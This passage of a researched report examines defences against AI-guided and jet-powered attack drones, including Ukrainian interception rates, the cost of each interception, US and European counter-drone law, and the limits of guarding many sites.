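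The drone also needs suitable pictures. An expert quoted in UNN's *Нечутливі до РЕБ, але залежні від баз даних* (2026) thinks Russia cannot use the method on a large scale until it has built an image database. Beskrestnov says ordinary Google images are enough for basic orientation. Both may be right, since finding a city takes less detail than finding one building in it. Beskrestnov also warns that Ukraine may have to dim its road lights if such drones attack in large numbers at night (Stanovych, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, 2026).

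How well jamming still works is hard to measure. A soldier in a jamming unit told Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare* that when a Shahed misses, crews cannot be sure they caused it. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, says AI guidance makes strike drones such as the Hornet "much more resistant" to jamming, a weaker claim than Beskrestnov's.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) urged Ukraine and its partners to invest in physical defences that don't depend on jamming. Some were very simple, such as the nets Ukrainian forces were hanging along the Donetsk region highways that Russian drones attacked.

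### What Ukraine shoots down

Most published interception figures cover Shahed-type drones, which are far larger than FPV drones and mostly fly to points their crews have set in advance. Russia launched nearly 55,000 of them in 2025, including decoys, and Ukraine destroyed 85.8%, according to Zaichenko's *Evolution of threat*. CSIS put the rate at about 64% for the first ten months of that year, according to Censor.NET's *In 10 months, Russia launched more than 44,000 "Shaheds"* (2025), which would mean 36% of the drones got through rather than 14%. The two counts may treat decoys and jammed drones differently, and Ukrainian officials have an interest in reporting success.

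Ukraine's interception rate then improved, from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Russia responded with jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. Over the same period, the overall interception rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8%, which the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) equates with 160 more hits on infrastructure. The share of drones that got through rose by a third, from 9.9% to 13.2%.

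Since then Ukraine has been catching up:

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | About 55% | Not given |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December, commander-in-chief's estimate | At least 80% | 95–100% |

*Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the September and December figures, and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the November ones. The commander's estimate for ordinary drones is more optimistic than the General Staff's count from a week earlier.

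*Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 drones that month and Ukraine destroyed 4,859. Together with the two rates, these totals imply that about 3,900 of the drones launched had jet engines. Jet-powered drones therefore made up about 60% of the launches but more than 80% of the drones that Ukraine failed to destroy.

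Speed explains much of this. The first jet version flew at 300–350 kilometres an hour, about twice as fast as the propeller version, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). A drone that Ukraine detects 25 kilometres away arrives in about nine minutes at 165 kilometres an hour and in under five at 325. Camera navigation may also have contributed, but Ukraine's biggest setback of 2026 seems to have come mainly from a better engine, which no one can get by copying an AI model.

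These rates are weak evidence about small drones. A quadcopter is slower than a Shahed, but it is harder to see on radar and may take off close to its target. At 20 metres a second, it covers 2 kilometres in 100 seconds.

### The cost of stopping one drone

A missile is an expensive way to stop a cheap drone. Air Force Times compares a Patriot interceptor at over $3 million with a Shahed at $35,000, a ratio of about 85 to 1. Interceptor drones, which chase the attacking drone and ram it or explode next to it, have reversed this. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and Ukraine's president puts their average success rate at over 60%. The cost of each success is:

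cost per drone stopped = price of an interceptor ÷ chance that it succeeds

At 60%, that comes to between $5,000 and $8,300, less than a quarter of the price of a Shahed. An adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of interceptors at up to $3,000 and the cost of a Shahed at up to $50,000, which favours the defender even more.

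The 60% figure may cover only the flights that found a target. In February 2026 interceptors flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, roughly one for every four flights. If every flight used up an interceptor, destroying one drone would cost $12,600 to $21,000. That is still less than the price of a Shahed, but it excludes radar and crews.

The defender's advantage shrinks against jet drones. Stopping one costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). The low end of that range requires interceptors fast enough to catch a jet drone, which Ukraine is still working to produce in large numbers. F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones, according to Fenbert, but Ukraine is short of missiles for the fighters. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively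 — and affordably* (2026) adds that flying fighters against drones wears out the aircraft faster than Ukraine can sustain. Jet drones also cost Russia several times as much as the old ones, according to estimates cited by Meduza.

The defender's cost disadvantage is greatest when the attacking drone is very cheap. Stopping a $480 FPV drone with a $5,000 defense costs about ten times as much as the drone. A net over a road, or a gun that fires ordinary ammunition, makes more sense against drones that cheap.

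A defence can be worthwhile even if it costs more than the drone it stops, because the drone might have destroyed something far more valuable. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shaheds for each target it strikes, or about ten drones at $35,000 each. Increasing the share of drones stopped from 90% to 95% doubles the number the attacker needs for each hit.

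### The source of the AI makes no difference

Nets, guns and radar work equally well whether a drone runs a stolen military model, a published model or one its builder trained at home. Unlike protecting model weights, interception also works against drones built with free software, which are probably more common than those with stolen models.

A stolen model may be slightly easier to defend against than one trained in secret, because its original owner has the same weights and can test which decoys and camouflage work against it instead of guessing. This works as long as the thief has not retrained the model much.

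Defenders can also use AI. Meduza describes Ukrainian interceptors with terminal guidance, which the operator mainly has to launch toward the target. But the unit commander interviewed by Air Force Times said in March that pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes failed. Recognising a drone against the sky should be easier than recognising a camouflaged vehicle in a field, so these features will probably improve quickly.

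### Who may stop a drone outside a war

Until recently, only a few federal agencies in the United States could lawfully stop a drone. Fox Rothschild's *Counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026) explains that local police risked breaking the federal wiretapping law if they read a drone's radio signals, and the federal law against destroying aircraft if they shot it down.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, exempts trained state and local police and prison officers from those laws in certain circumstances. They may detect, track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. An airport executives' association says the act is meant to protect places including key infrastructure, entertainment venues, stadiums and prisons (AAAE's *Drone Mitigation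 Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement* (2025)). The defence law containing the act also extended federal agencies' powers through 2028 (Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026)).

The detailed rules came out on 1 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The men's football World Cup, one of the events that had made the matter urgent, had started almost three weeks earlier. Federal agencies could already protect the matches. Congress had also provided $500 million in grants across 2026 and 2027, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*. The first $250 million went to the 11 American states that hosted matches and to the Washington area, for equipment to detect, track and stop drones. The FBI trained local officers at a centre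 in Alabama.

Jamming remains in dispute. CTIA, the US wireless trade association, has asked the Federal Communications Commission to reconsider several counter-drone decisions, arguing that one contradicts the commission's own reading of the law on jamming. A jammer used against drones near a stadium could also cut off phone service.

In Europe, each country decides who may stop a drone, because policing and defence are national matters. Lithuania's parliament gave its army wider powers to shoot down drones in September 2025. The next month, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police do so. In Britain, a 2021 law lets police order a pilot to land a drone, but a pilot who has no link to the drone cannot comply.

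Onboard autonomy probably weakens civilian defences more than military ones. Police near a crowd have good reason to prefer radio methods, such as taking over the drone's controls and landing it, because bullets and wreckage can hurt the people below. These methods work on drones flown by careless hobbyists, which also broadcast an identification signal if they follow the rules, but they fail against a drone that doesn't receive radio commands. The police then need radar or cameras to find it, and a net or an interceptor to bring it down safely.

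The new American powers also exclude private guards, so a power company still has to call the police, who would need to arrive within minutes. Even the military has had trouble with its legal powers. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that bases lacked consistent guidance on when they could act against drones, and that a base in Arizona where F-35 pilots train was not on the list of sites with full protection.

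### Too many targets to guard

The main objection to relying on interception is that nobody can defend everything. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, argues that in a long industrial war the attacker can almost always send more than the defender can afford to stop.

In peacetime, there would be far fewer drones but many more places to protect. A radar that can reliably spot a small drone 3 kilometres away covers about 28 square kilometres. Berlin would need at least 32 such radars and Germany more than 12,000, even if no buildings or hills blocked their view. Each radar would also need a crew with the means and legal power to stop a drone.

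Guarded sites are not completely safe either. If a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 65%. Ukraine, which has more practice at stopping drones than any other country, still tells its people not to ignore air-raid alerts.

Governments don't need to protect every place equally, although the objection is right about complete protection. Power stations, airports and full stadiums are few enough to guard, and an attack on one of them could do exceptional harm. Ordinary streets will have no radar or interceptors, so protecting people there depends on catching the attacker before launch, as police did in the plots that Paterson and Khalil describe.
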